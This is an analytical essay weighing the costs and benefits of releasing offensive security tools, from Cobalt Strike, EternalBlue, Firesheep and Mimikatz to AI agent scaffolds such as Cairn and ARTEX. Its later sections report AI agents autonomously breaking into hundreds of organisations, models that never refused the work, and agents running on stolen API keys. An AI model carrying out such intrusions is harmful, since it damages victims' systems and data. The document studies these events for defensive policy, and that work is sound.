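If a gang replaces Cobalt Strike with Sliver and attacks the same victims, the campaign has prevented only the attacks it interrupted in the meantime. Learning a new tool takes some effort, but probably not much for people who do this for a living. Less capable ransomware affiliates, who often follow other people's instructions, may have more trouble. Attackers also still use Cobalt Strike. In September 2026, Recorded Future (2026) listed Cobalt Strike's Beacon among the malware it most often saw attackers use after exploiting a vulnerability.

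### Brute Ratel

Brute Ratel is a closed commercial framework similar to Cobalt Strike. It came out in 2020, and a cracked version of its server software leaked on underground forums in 2022, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025). Restricting access therefore kept it out of general circulation for about two years.

Recorded Future's detections of Brute Ratel rose significantly between 2023 and 2024. The company thinks the leak and the growing attention to Cobalt Strike were both likely reasons. If it is right about the second, the campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike pushed some criminals towards pirated Brute Ratel.

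Few criminals may have used Brute Ratel, though. It entered Spamhaus's top 20 only in the second half of 2024, with 67 servers, against 495 for Sliver and 3,737 for Cobalt Strike. Spamhaus said Brute Ratel was detected often because of one affiliate of the criminals behind Latrodectus, a program that installs other malware. Police disrupted Latrodectus in May 2025, and both it and Brute Ratel dropped out of the top 20 in the first half of that year.

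A leak can evidently make a tool available to any criminal without making it popular. When Brute Ratel leaked in 2022, it offered criminals little that was new, because they could already use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike or one of several free control frameworks. It might have done far more damage if it had leaked in 2012.

### FireEye's tools and EternalBlue

In December 2020 the security company FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, announced that state-backed hackers had stolen the tools its red teams used to test customers. It published detection rules for the tools at the same time, along with a list of vulnerabilities that organisations should patch. None of the tools relied on a zero-day, so defenders could fix everything on the list.

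No wave of attacks using the stolen FireEye tools is known to have followed. The countermeasures may have helped, but the theft also posed less risk than a public leak would have. The thieves are not known to have published the tools, and hackers who could break into FireEye presumably had good tools already. As far as anyone knows, less capable criminals, who would have gained the most, never got a copy.

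The leak of EternalBlue was much more damaging. The NSA had kept this exploit for a Windows flaw for its own use. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers posted the exploit online in April. In May, WannaCry, ransomware that spreads between computers on its own, used it to reach machines around the world, including those of many British hospitals. In June, NotPetya, destructive malware that crippled the shipping company Maersk among others, also used the exploit.

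Users therefore had about two months to install the patch before WannaCry appeared. At the pace Kenna and Cyentia later measured for Microsoft's products, roughly 15% of machines would still have been vulnerable. That is plenty for a program that spreads by itself, and many hospitals patch more slowly than Kenna's customers.

FireEye's response would have done less against EternalBlue. Detection rules only help organisations that install them, and those that hadn't installed a two-month-old patch were unlikely to install detection rules quickly. EternalBlue was also more useful to attackers. It gave anyone who could adapt it a reliable way into unpatched Windows computers worldwide, while FireEye's tools saved skilled attackers some work.

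Keeping an exploit secret also does harm that keeping a framework private doesn't. While only the NSA knew about the flaw, Microsoft couldn't fix it, and every Windows user remained exposed to anyone else who found it. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike only to vetted customers, which doesn't stop any vendor from fixing its software.

### What licensing bought

Famous leaks are poor evidence of how often restricted tools leak, because tools that stay private don't get reported. Recorded Future's list of the 20 testing tools with the most servers in 2024 gives a rough idea of what happens to less publicized tools. Seventeen were at least partly open source. The other three were closed commercial products, but two had leaked to criminal forums and the third had a free version. So attackers could get some version of every tool on the list without buying it.

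That is some evidence that restriction works while it lasts. The evidence is weak because trackers are bad at recognising private tools, and because a product with few customers would have few servers even if criminals could get it. But if restricted tools reached attackers as easily as free ones, one would expect at least a few expensive, unleaked products near the top.

Licensing delayed the leak of Brute Ratel by about two years. In a sense, it still delays criminals' access to Cobalt Strike, because each new version goes first to paying customers and criminals have to steal and crack it again. The delay is more useful when defenders spend it writing detection rules for the versions that have already leaked, as Google did.

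Licensing also lets Fortra, as the copyright owner, ask a court for help against unauthorised use of Cobalt Strike and tell websites to remove unauthorised copies. Fortra knows who its customers are, so it can treat other copies as unauthorised, and it helps customers find out whether somebody has compromised their licences. Without Fortra's customer list, an investigator who finds a Cobalt Strike server can't easily tell whether it belongs to a criminal or to a red team running an authorised test.

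None of this protected the Irish hospitals in 2021. The court order came two years later, after cracked copies had circulated for years, and the campaign needed Microsoft's lawyers, police in several countries and many automated takedown notices. A small company or single developer selling a licensed tool has the same legal rights as Fortra but could hardly afford to enforce them on this scale.

The vendor's right to object also applies only to its own product. A criminal who switches from a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike to Sliver breaks no licence by running it, because Sliver's licence allows anyone to use it. Police can still seize his server for what he does with the tool, as they did with about 300 servers behind several kinds of malware in May 2025, but they first have to show that he is committing crimes.

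## Releases that led to fixes and better detection

Taking down pirated copies of Cobalt Strike did not make victims' computers harder to break into. Defenders gain more when a release leads someone to remove a weakness altogether. Kenna and Cyentia found no sign that published exploit code made organisations patch sooner, but a few releases could have worked very well without showing up in their averages. The best-known candidate is Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser that Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher presented at a conference in San Diego in October 2010.

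### What Firesheep made visible

In 2010 most big websites encrypted the login page but not the rest of the visit. After the login, a site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends with every request so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. On an open wireless network, anyone nearby could copy an unencrypted cookie and use the account. Sites could prevent this by using HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, on every page.

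Krebs on Security (2010) quotes Butler's complaint that people had already talked this problem "to death". Butler's post *Firesheep, a day later* (codebutler) lists earlier tools that exploited the same weakness: two from the firm Errata Security in 2007, another in 2008 and one aimed at Facebook in 2009. Each got some press, and very little changed. Firesheep did the same thing with a simpler interface, and people downloaded it more than 129,000 times in little over a day. Butler and Gallagher (2010), in *Firesheep*, put total downloads at 919,997 by 9 December.

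The earlier tools gave attackers the same ability as Firesheep and differed mainly in requiring more skill. Website owners could ignore a tool that only experts could run, but Firesheep embarrassed them because anybody with a browser could run it. That ease of use put pressure on the companies and also put their users at risk.

Nobody knows how many accounts people hijacked with Firesheep. Gawker's *The Facebook Setting You Should Change as Quickly as Possible* mentions a blogger who took 20 to 40 Facebook identities in half an hour at a New York Starbucks. If one downloader in a hundred did the same thing once, they would have hijacked roughly 180,000 to 370,000 accounts. Most of these people were probably curious rather than criminal, but The Harvard Crimson (2010) pointed out that snooping does more damage in classrooms and libraries, where people know one another, than among strangers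 in a café.

Microsoft's antivirus software was flagging Firesheep within about a week. Butler called this censorship in the codebutler post *Firesheep, a week later*. The flagging may have put off some casual users, but it couldn't protect their victims directly, because Firesheep ran on the snooper's laptop, where the victim's antivirus software couldn't detect it.

### How soon the large sites moved

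Facebook responded that it was already testing encryption across the site and hoped to offer it as an option in the coming months, according to Adweek's *Facebook Admits it Can't Yet Protect Users from Firesheep*. Rice (2011) announced the option on 26 January in *Building More Secure Applications for Users*, and Twitter (2011) added a similar setting in March. Twitter turned encryption on for everyone in February 2012, according to eWeek's *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users* (2012). Facebook turned it on for North American users first and for the rest by July 2013.

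| Change | Date | Time since Firesheep |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook offers encryption as an option | January 2011 | 3 months |
| Twitter offers it as an option | March 2011 | 5 months |
| Twitter makes it the default | February 2012 | 16 months |
| Facebook makes it the default for everyone | July 2013 | 33 months |

Optional encryption protects only the people who turn it on. About 35% of Facebook's users had done so before the company began switching people over, according to Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013). The others remained vulnerable until Facebook switched them over, in some cases nearly three years after Firesheep came out.

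Some users tried to protect themselves by installing HTTPS Everywhere, an add-on that requests encryption wherever a site offers it. Esguerra, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported more than 50,000 new installations. That was less than half the number of downloads Firesheep had in roughly its first day, and the add-on did nothing on sites that offered no encryption.

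Facebook had practical reasons for the delay. Outside developers had to encrypt the apps that ran inside its pages, and the company gave them 150 days. Setting up an encrypted connection also takes extra exchanges between browser and server, which could add about 40 milliseconds for a user in Vancouver and 600 for one in Jakarta. Facebook had to build equipment closer to its users to shorten that wait. Bad publicity can make a company start such work sooner but probably can't make it go much faster.

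### Whether they would have moved anyway

Google acted before Facebook. It made encryption compulsory for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep's release, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook boosts security with SSL encryption*. Firesheep therefore didn't prompt Google's change, and if Facebook's spokesperson was right about the tests, it didn't start Facebook's work either.

Facebook had another reason to hurry. During the Tunisian uprising, the country's internet providers were stealing Facebook users' passwords on a huge scale. Threatpost (2011) reports that the company responded by sending all Tunisian traffic over encrypted connections. It announced optional encryption for everyone else in the same month that the uprising succeeded. Facebook had been testing encryption for some time, so the Tunisian attacks probably didn't cause the announcement, but they may have affected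 its timing.

New America's *Case Study #1* credits Firesheep with publicizing the web's lack of encryption, a problem Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated in a coffee shop. But it attributes most of the web's move to encryption to Chinese hacking and to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. The encrypted share of web traffic rose from 13% in 2014 to more than half by the end of 2016, helped by Let's Encrypt, a service that made encryption much cheaper and easier to set up.

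*The Cracked Cookie Jar*, by Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, calls Firesheep a catalyst for encrypting the most sensitive activity, such as logins, but reports that many accounts were still exposed in 2016. That year, the researchers monitored about 15% of the traffic on their university's public wireless network for 30 days and found 282,459 accounts, some possibly counted more than once, exposing cookies that an eavesdropper could misuse. These included accounts at Google, Yahoo and Amazon, which had encrypted only some of their pages.

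Firesheep probably sped up the adoption of encryption by some months at a few large companies, and by much less elsewhere. Facebook had so many users that even a few months of earlier encryption would have protected a great many people.

### Mimikatz

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, wrote Mimikatz as a side project to learn more about Windows security and the C programming language. It extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer. An intruder has to control the computer first, so Mimikatz doesn't help anyone break into a network. But if an administrator has logged in to that computer, the administrator's password may give the intruder access to hundreds of others.

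According to InsideHook, which summarises an article in *Wired*, Delpy also wanted to prove that Windows had a serious flaw in how it handled passwords. On a visit to Russia, he returned to his hotel room to find a man at his laptop, most likely trying to steal the program. SecurityWeek describes a second encounter, at a conference in Moscow, where another man demanded a copy on a USB stick right after Delpy's talk. Delpy handed it over and immediately released the code publicly, because he believed that defenders should understand a program that criminals were likely to use against them.

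Delpy had agreed to give the talk because he assumed that state hackers already knew how Mimikatz worked, which SecurityWeek calls a mistaken impression. By the time he published the code, though, at least one worrying stranger had a copy. Publication let defenders study what that stranger had, but it also gave the program to everyone else. Delpy could have shared the code only with Microsoft and a few security companies, but thousands of other organisations also needed to know about the problem.

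Microsoft eventually changed how Windows handles logins. Windows 8.1, released in 2013, stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default, and business editions of Windows 10 could keep login secrets in an isolated part of the computer. These changes also protect against tools that were never published, which is the best argument for Delpy's release. But the protection came mainly with new versions of Windows, and many companies run old versions for years.

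Attackers could use Mimikatz before anyone upgraded. SecurityWeek calls it a staple of cybercriminals and a main feature of two ransomware outbreaks, NotPetya and BadRabbit. Microsoft found that NotPetya carried a password-stealing tool with code similar to that of Mimikatz. CIO's *What is Mimikatz?* (2019) describes NotPetya more simply as a combination of Mimikatz and leaked NSA exploits such as EternalBlue.

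NotPetya was so destructive because it combined EternalBlue with stolen administrator passwords. EternalBlue could infect only machines without Microsoft's patch, but the passwords worked on patched machines too. A company that had patched nearly everything could still lose its whole network after NotPetya reached one computer.

Western governments blamed NotPetya on Russian military intelligence, which could presumably have written its own password stealer. Delpy's release may have saved it some work without being necessary for the attack. The case that the release helped ordinary gangs is stronger. Attackers mostly ignored the other free password stealers in Litvak's study, so the popularity of Mimikatz suggests it offered something criminals couldn't easily get on underground forums.

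### Weighing a fix against the attacks that come before it

Suppose attackers with private tools already exploit a weakness *U* times a year. Somebody publishes a tool, which adds *A* attacks a year until a fix reaches users *t* years later. The publicity also brings the fix forward by *d* years. If the fix stops all the attacks, then

attacks prevented = *U* × *d*

attacks added = *A* × *t*

In a hypothetical case, private tools exploit a weakness 100 times a year, and releasing a public tool adds 50 attacks a year until users get the fix. If users get the fix one year after the release instead of four, the release prevents 300 attacks and adds 50. If they get it after eight years instead of ten, the release prevents 200 attacks and adds 400.

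Firesheep's effect on Facebook looks more like the first example, and Mimikatz looks more like the second. Nobody has the figures to be sure, but Mimikatz probably did more harm than good in its first several years, because criminals adopted it faster than companies replaced old computers. The balance should have improved as protected versions of Windows spread.

In this calculation, the benefit of a release also depends on premise 1. If nobody was exploiting the weakness privately, *U* is zero and an earlier fix prevents no attacks, unless attackers would have discovered it later. So if Delpy was wrong about how much state hackers knew, his release prevented fewer attacks than he expected and may have added more.

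Penetration testers could use Mimikatz to show a company whether an intruder on one laptop could take over its other computers. The company could then restrict where its administrators logged in, without waiting for Microsoft to release a fix.

### How public code becomes a detection rule

Defenders who can't fix a weakness may still be able to detect attacks that exploit it. If attackers build malware from public code, the malware contains recognisable patterns from that code. Litvak used such patterns to map the tools attackers had borrowed, then turned them into rules that flag new malware.

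To detect an exploit, an analyst needs to know what traces it leaves in the victim's logs. She reads the code or runs it against a vulnerable machine in a lab, and might find that it requests an unusual web address and then makes the server start a program it wouldn't normally run. She writes a rule that matches those events, checks that ordinary traffic doesn't trigger it, and shares it.

Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, measured how far detection rules lag behind published exploits. They surveyed 14,933 public proofs of concept for 7,031 flaws, then studied 45 flaws closely. Only 37 of the 45 received a detection rule in the three public collections they checked. For 33 of those, a Python proof of concept was public before the first rule, by a median of 22 days.

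An opponent of release can fairly describe this as three weeks in which anyone could download the exploit and no published rule would detect it. Attacks now often begin within days of a flaw's disclosure, so many of the rules were probably published after the first attacks. Some security companies may have had private rules earlier, but those would have protected only their customers.

Supporters can reply that without the code, the rules might have come even later. Shoaib and colleagues found some evidence for this. The rules they generated from exploits contained 136 specific values, such as web addresses and file names, and the official descriptions of the flaws mentioned only 5 of them. An analyst with only the description would have had very little to search for. But we can't tell from the 22 days where analysts got their information. Some may have studied the public exploit, and others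 the logs of real attacks.

Even if analysts needed the exploit to write detection rules, the public didn't need it. Its author could have sent it privately to the people who write those rules, or published a detection rule first. FireEye published rules for detecting its stolen tools without publishing the tools. Sharing code privately is still risky because it can leak.

Shoaib and colleagues also built Encore, a program that could remove most of the delay. It reads a Python exploit without running it and produces detection rules in a median of 0.8 seconds. It is sensible not to run the code, because earlier researchers estimated that about 2.5% of the public repositories they examined were themselves malicious.

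Encore's rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, but for 31 of these they matched only a request to the vulnerable part of a website, which ordinary visitors may also use. In tests with 27,081 harmless requests, such rules raised 9,113 false alarms, far too many for a company to rely on them. For the other 12 flaws, Encore's rules matched the exploit itself and raised no false alarms on those requests. Given the same exploits, two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote rules that detected attacks on 32 and 31 flaws respectively, with more false alarms.

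The most encouraging result for supporters of release is that Encore's rules caught exploits by other authors. None of the attacks in the test logs came from the code that Encore had analysed. Anyone who exploits the same flaw has to send a request to roughly the same place, so one published exploit can help defenders catch an attacker who wrote his own. A rule that recognises a framework such as Metasploit doesn't give defenders this advantage against an intruder with a private framework.

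The 22-day figure is a rough guide because the 45 flaws aren't a random sample. Nearly all were in web applications or similar equipment, and the researchers needed a usable exploit and logs of an attack for each one. If programs like Encore work as well outside the laboratory, the delay could shrink to hours, at least for organisations that keep the right logs and have somebody to read them.

Public tools also help people train and let red teams simulate realistic attacks. Both benefits are plausible, since someone who has watched Mimikatz run in an exercise should recognise it sooner in a real break-in. Litvak complained in 2020 that neither side had much evidence, and that applies here too. A good test would compare how quickly similar organisations catch real intruders with and without such exercises. But this test would measure the value of the exercises more than the value of public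 release, because red teams can also run them with licensed tools.

### When defenders gain

Firesheep worked best where one party could fix the weakness. Facebook controlled its own servers, so reporters knew whom to call and the company couldn't blame anybody else. No single party could fix millions of smaller websites. Many of them switched to encryption years later, when companies that ran large numbers of sites, such as Cloudflare and WordPress, turned it on for all of them. Microsoft was in the same position as Facebook because only it could change Windows.

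Facebook's and Microsoft's fixes reached people in different ways. A website can protect all its users without asking them to do anything, although Facebook took 33 months to do so. Microsoft could improve Windows, but it couldn't make a factory replace a ten-year-old computer. Two equally severe flaws can therefore call for different decisions about release if one is in an online service and the other is in equipment that nobody updates.

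A demonstration also achieves more when the responsible party has known about the weakness and neglected it. Three years of earlier tools had failed to get the websites that Firesheep targeted to fix the problem, so a fix may have been a long way off without Firesheep. If a vendor is already preparing a patch, publishing an exploit can hardly speed it up and mostly adds attacks. Vendors patch many serious flaws without a public demonstration, which may be one reason Kenna and Cyentia found no benefit on average.

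A control framework such as AdaptixC2 doesn't depend on one particular flaw, so its author can't use the release to pressure a vendor into a fix. Defenders can benefit only by practicing against the framework and learning to detect it, and the author can help with detection by publishing rules on the day of release.

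## What attackers and defenders have done with AI agent scaffolds

Metasploit and AdaptixC2 save attackers work on single steps, but a Metasploit user still has to pick the exploit, and an AdaptixC2 user has to decide what to do on each computer they control. An agent scaffold also makes most of the decisions between steps. Having to make those decisions used to limit how many victims one person could attack at once. In the second half of 2026, criminals and state-linked groups targeted well over a thousand websites and organisations with free scaffolds, and got into a minority of them.

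### What a scaffold automates

Cairn is a free scaffold that attackers have used heavily. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, explains how it works in *Inside Cairn* (2026). The user enters a starting point and a goal. The model then works towards the goal in a loop, taking one action at a time, and Cairn records each result as a new fact. Several agents can share the same list of facts, so if one finds a password, the others can use it. A person can add hints to the list but doesn't have to.

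Nothing in this loop is specific to hacking. Fagerland calls Cairn a general problem-solving engine, and its author has written that it was not designed for attacks. ARTEX is a penetration-testing tool, with separate agents for different parts of a break-in. Neither comes with a language model, so users connect whichever one they like.

A simple formula shows why this matters to an attacker:

break-ins = (hours worked ÷ hours of attention per target) × success rate

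Suppose a hacker works 40 hours a week, spends 20 hours on each target and gets into half of them, so he manages one break-in a week. With a scaffold he might need only 15 minutes per target, to enter the goal and read the result, so he could try 160 targets in the same week. Even if the agents get into only 8% of them, compared with his 50%, he would break into about 13 companies a week instead of one.

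### Earlier warnings

In 2025, security companies got an early look at the problem through two free tools, HexStrike AI and Villager. HexStrike AI connects language models to a large collection of existing hacking programs. Soon after its release, the security firm Check Point found forum users discussing how to use it to exploit newly disclosed flaws in Citrix equipment, and some claimed to have succeeded. Forum users exaggerate, so this was better evidence of interest than of break-ins. Villager, from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, had roughly 10,000 downloads in its first two months. Straiker, the security firm that publicized it, worried that attackers would adopt it widely, as they had Cobalt Strike.

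Stronger evidence came from an attack that used neither tool. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had built its own scaffold around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used it against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but the group succeeded in only a few cases. The attack happened months before ARTEX came out, so at least one state group did not need to wait for a published scaffold.

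### Cairn

*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a single campaign. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. They gained access to or took data from 10 of them, according to *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026). Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, four worked on human rights or civil society, and three worked on defence. Unit 42 thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China and that one person or a small team ran all the operations.

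The shortest operation took 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. The attackers often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records.

All 25 operations ran on open-weight models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek, and none of the models refused the work. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such models privately, where no AI company can notice the misuse and cut off access.

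These attackers had modified Cairn and given it a set of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. For one target, somebody had collected inside details about the company's remote-access system before the agents started. A group this capable could probably have written a basic scaffold, but it evidently preferred to start from a free one.

A second operator, whom Fagerland watched in October, wanted money. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking criminal who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, while doing almost none of the work himself. The full story, which Claims Journal carried as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), adds that his agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks. Fagerland estimated that he used $5,000 worth of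 AI, or about $50 per successful break-in. That is roughly $4 per site tried.

A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours, so the 100 successes took around 2,300 hours, not counting the 1,100 failures. One person working eight hours a day for three weeks would work 168 hours. A skilled human would presumably have needed less than 23 hours for some of these sites, but could not have attempted all 1,200 in that time.

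The $50 figure covers the AI but not the criminal's servers or time. It may also understate the cost of a profitable break-in, because a break-in counted as a success even if it yielded little of value. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, told Reuters that the hackers had reached a standalone site with only product support information. Deere had no indication that anyone had seen sensitive information, and the site at the engine maker Cummins belonged to an outside vendor. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took in total. A criminal who wants payment details might get nothing from most such sites, so his cost per profitable break-in could be several hundred dollars.

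Unlike the group that Unit 42 studied, this hacker seems to have combined DeepSeek's model with Claude Code. So Anthropic could in principle have noticed and blocked part of the campaign, but he could still have used open-weight models.

Fagerland found these operations because their owners had left Cairn's control panels open to the internet. More than 20 panels looked malicious. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, belonged to one Chinese-speaking group. That group targeted online shops in the same four countries as the criminal in the Reuters story, and the two are very likely the same operation. In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, Arghire (2026) counts at least three sets of attackers using Cairn.

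The sample includes only people who left a control panel unprotected. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open panels and assumes that state hackers know how to secure theirs. But Unit 42's case shows that state-sponsored attackers also use Cairn, and according to Sabin, Google has linked it to an intrusion in the American aerospace industry.

### ARTEX

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, and Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints much of it. Attackers were using ARTEX by August, within weeks of its July release. Their targets included banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and law firms. In South Korea, criminals used it to steal about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes these attacks and similar ones in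 Japan as national scandals.

State-linked groups also adopted ARTEX. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) covers two cases. In one, Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in an attack that started at ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. The group gained privileged access to several organisations less than three hours after first targeting them.

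CrowdStrike, another security company, traced a campaign in October to a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries on several continents. It got far enough to plant malware at nine of them.

Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models. They then ran their agents on the stolen keys, and the agents found more keys. An attacker who can do this doesn't even need the $50. Other companies were paying for the attacks, which limits how much higher AI prices would deter criminals.

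The total number of attacks is unknown. CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving agent scaffolds, but it gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks and also gives no count. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI announced no arrests or charges. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency had confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). That count may be too low, because investigators can usually see only what happened on the victim's computers, so they have to infer from the speed and patterns of activity whether a person or an agent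 was responsible.

### CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI

CISA named five scaffolds in its December alert: ARTEX, Cairn, HexStrike AI, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Attackers were using CyberStrikeAI before ARTEX existed. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries. He relied on weak passwords and exposed systems, and generally moved on when a network was well defended. The security firm Team Cymru then found CyberStrikeAI running on a server linked to the campaign. This ties the tool to the attacker but doesn't show how many of the break-ins it helped with.

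There is less public evidence about PentAGI, a free scaffold in which several agents divide up a penetration test. CISA lists it among the tools of concern but does not say how many incidents involved it.

### What investigators agree on

Investigators broadly agree that scaffolds have made attacks faster and more numerous, and that the agents mostly exploit familiar weaknesses. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity. CISA found that attackers were using the same tactics against the same vulnerabilities, only faster and against more organisations at once. Patching, strong passwords and fewer exposed systems therefore still protect a company, but it can no longer rely on attackers lacking the time to target it.

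The success rates are consistent with this pattern. The table also includes a campaign that Unit 42 described in July, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker ran DeepSeek's model with Hermes Agent, a general-purpose scaffold.

| Attacker | Scaffold | Targets tried | Reported successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Unit 42's July report | Hermes Agent | more than 460 | 3 | under 1% |
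| Vapor Panda | ARTEX | more than 200 | 9 | under 5% |
| Criminal in the Reuters story | Cairn | more than 1,200 | more than 100 | about 8% |
| Suspected Chinese intelligence collectors | Cairn | at least 19 | 10 | about half |

The rates can't be used to compare the tools, because each investigator counted something different. CrowdStrike counted organisations where the attackers planted malware, while Unit 42's count of 10 includes any unauthorised access. The last group also chose its targets carefully and returned to those it had failed to breach. Still, three of the four campaigns failed more than nine times out of ten, though two of them produced a good number of victims.

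Agents also leave plenty of evidence. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, and some of it contained the tool's name. This supports the old argument that attackers who rely on popular tools are easier to catch.

But an alarm only helps if somebody responds in time. A company whose security staff start work at nine can't stop an intruder who arrived at four in the morning and had administrator access by seven. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Sabin that criminals may not care about the noise as long as they get the data before defenders stop them. He also said that firms that investigate break-ins were at capacity and that some were turning cases away. The FBI now advises companies to let software cut off stolen accounts and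 isolate infected machines automatically, and have people review the decision afterwards. That would make noisy attacks much easier to stop, but it will sometimes lock out an innocent employee, and small companies rarely have such systems.

### What they dispute

Fagerland and Unit 42 disagree about how sophisticated the agents are. Unit 42 saw nothing more complex than before. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost three decades, told Reuters that some of what he saw was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an amateur who runs other people's programs. In one case, agents that had failed to get into a large company's main website searched for related systems, found a neglected one and spent hours working out a way in.

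Both could be right, because persistence can look like sophistication to someone watching a successful attack. An expert might well have found the same way in but would rarely have spent a day on one online shop. The agents may therefore have made it worthwhile to use moderately advanced methods against unimportant targets. The FBI reports that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals and old applications.

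Observers also differ on how autonomous the attacks are. Fagerland sees proof that AI agents can carry out complex intrusions from start to finish on their own. The Hacker News points out that in the campaigns documented so far, people chose the targets and oversaw the runs. In the Hermes Agent case, the AI searched for targets and launched attacks by itself, but Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to the hacker's manual exploitation. Google's "exploit_agent" went further by choosing its own target and timing, but its operators are not known to have released it.

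The most important question in the dispute about release is whether scaffolds let unskilled people do what only skilled people could do before. The FBI believes they do, and writes in its alert that ARTEX lets attackers with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets. The documented cases support this less strongly than the alert suggests. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda are established groups, and the attackers in Unit 42's Cairn report had extended the tool. The criminal in the Reuters story gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, but had an automated system that picked out real online shops with enough traffic and checked that they took orders.

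Some beginners have very likely tried ARTEX, because it is easy to download. But a teenager who used it to break into one local business would probably not appear in security companies' reports. It is well established that scaffolds multiply what a competent attacker can do. They probably also turn incompetent people into competent attackers, but the evidence for this is weaker.

### How much the scaffold adds to the model

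An attacker needs both a scaffold and a model, and people can easily credit one with what the other did. If an attack's success depends almost entirely on the model, publishing another scaffold hardly matters, and anyone worried about attacks should worry about who can use the models. If a good scaffold makes a weak model dangerous, the scaffold's developer bears much more responsibility.

The ideal test would give the same model the same targets with and without the scaffold. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic ran something close to this in 2025. They built ten simulated networks and asked language models to break in, move from one machine to another and reach a goal such as stealing files. With ordinary access to the machines, none of the models, including the larger ones, fully succeeded on any network. The researchers then added Incalmo, software that turns a model's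 general instructions into exact commands. With Incalmo, the models reached at least part of the goal on nine of the ten networks, and some smaller models fully succeeded on five.

That very large effect came from software alone. The models' general approach had evidently been roughly right, but they kept getting the details wrong. The networks were artificial, though, and the researchers knew what kinds of attack Incalmo would have to carry out.

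The Stanford paper that defends the open release of an agent reports a test of its scaffold, ARTEMIS, on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS starts extra agents as it needs them and checks their findings before reporting them. The researchers compared it with ten professional testers and six existing agents. ARTEMIS finished second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, did worse than most of the professionals while using GPT-5, the same model as one version of ARTEMIS.

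This comparison is more relevant to the decision to release a scaffold than one between a scaffold and a bare model, because a criminal who can't get ARTEX will use a general agent rather than go back to copying commands out of a chat window. Companies and volunteers publish such agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Hermes Agent, for ordinary programming and office work. The added danger of an offensive scaffold is how much better it performs than the best of these agents, and in the Stanford test that gap was wide.

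The gap has probably narrowed since. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the software partly made up for weaknesses that are smaller in newer models. A better model makes fewer mistakes with exact commands, so it gains less from software that corrects them. Criminals have also succeeded with general-purpose agents. In August 2026, the Israeli firm Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations.

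The attackers' behaviour in Unit 42's Cairn report suggests that the model still matters a great deal. They ran 13 operations on Zhipu's GLM 5.2, eight on DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash and four on the stronger V4 Pro. They seem to have used Pro to retry targets where Flash had failed. They would have had little reason to change the model and keep the scaffold if they thought the scaffold decided the outcome. Without success rates for each model, it is unclear whether switching to Pro worked.

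Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that open-weight models are getting close to the best commercial ones and that their combination with ARTEX and Cairn is hitting organisations hard. This complicates dividing the blame, because how much a scaffold adds can depend on the model. Suppose an attacker with a weak model and no scaffold gets into 1% of his targets, either a strong model or a scaffold alone raises this to 3%, and both together raise it to 9%. The scaffold then adds two percentage points with a weak model and six with a strong one. Happe and colleagues' warning about stronger models therefore applies even to a scaffold that adds little when it is released.

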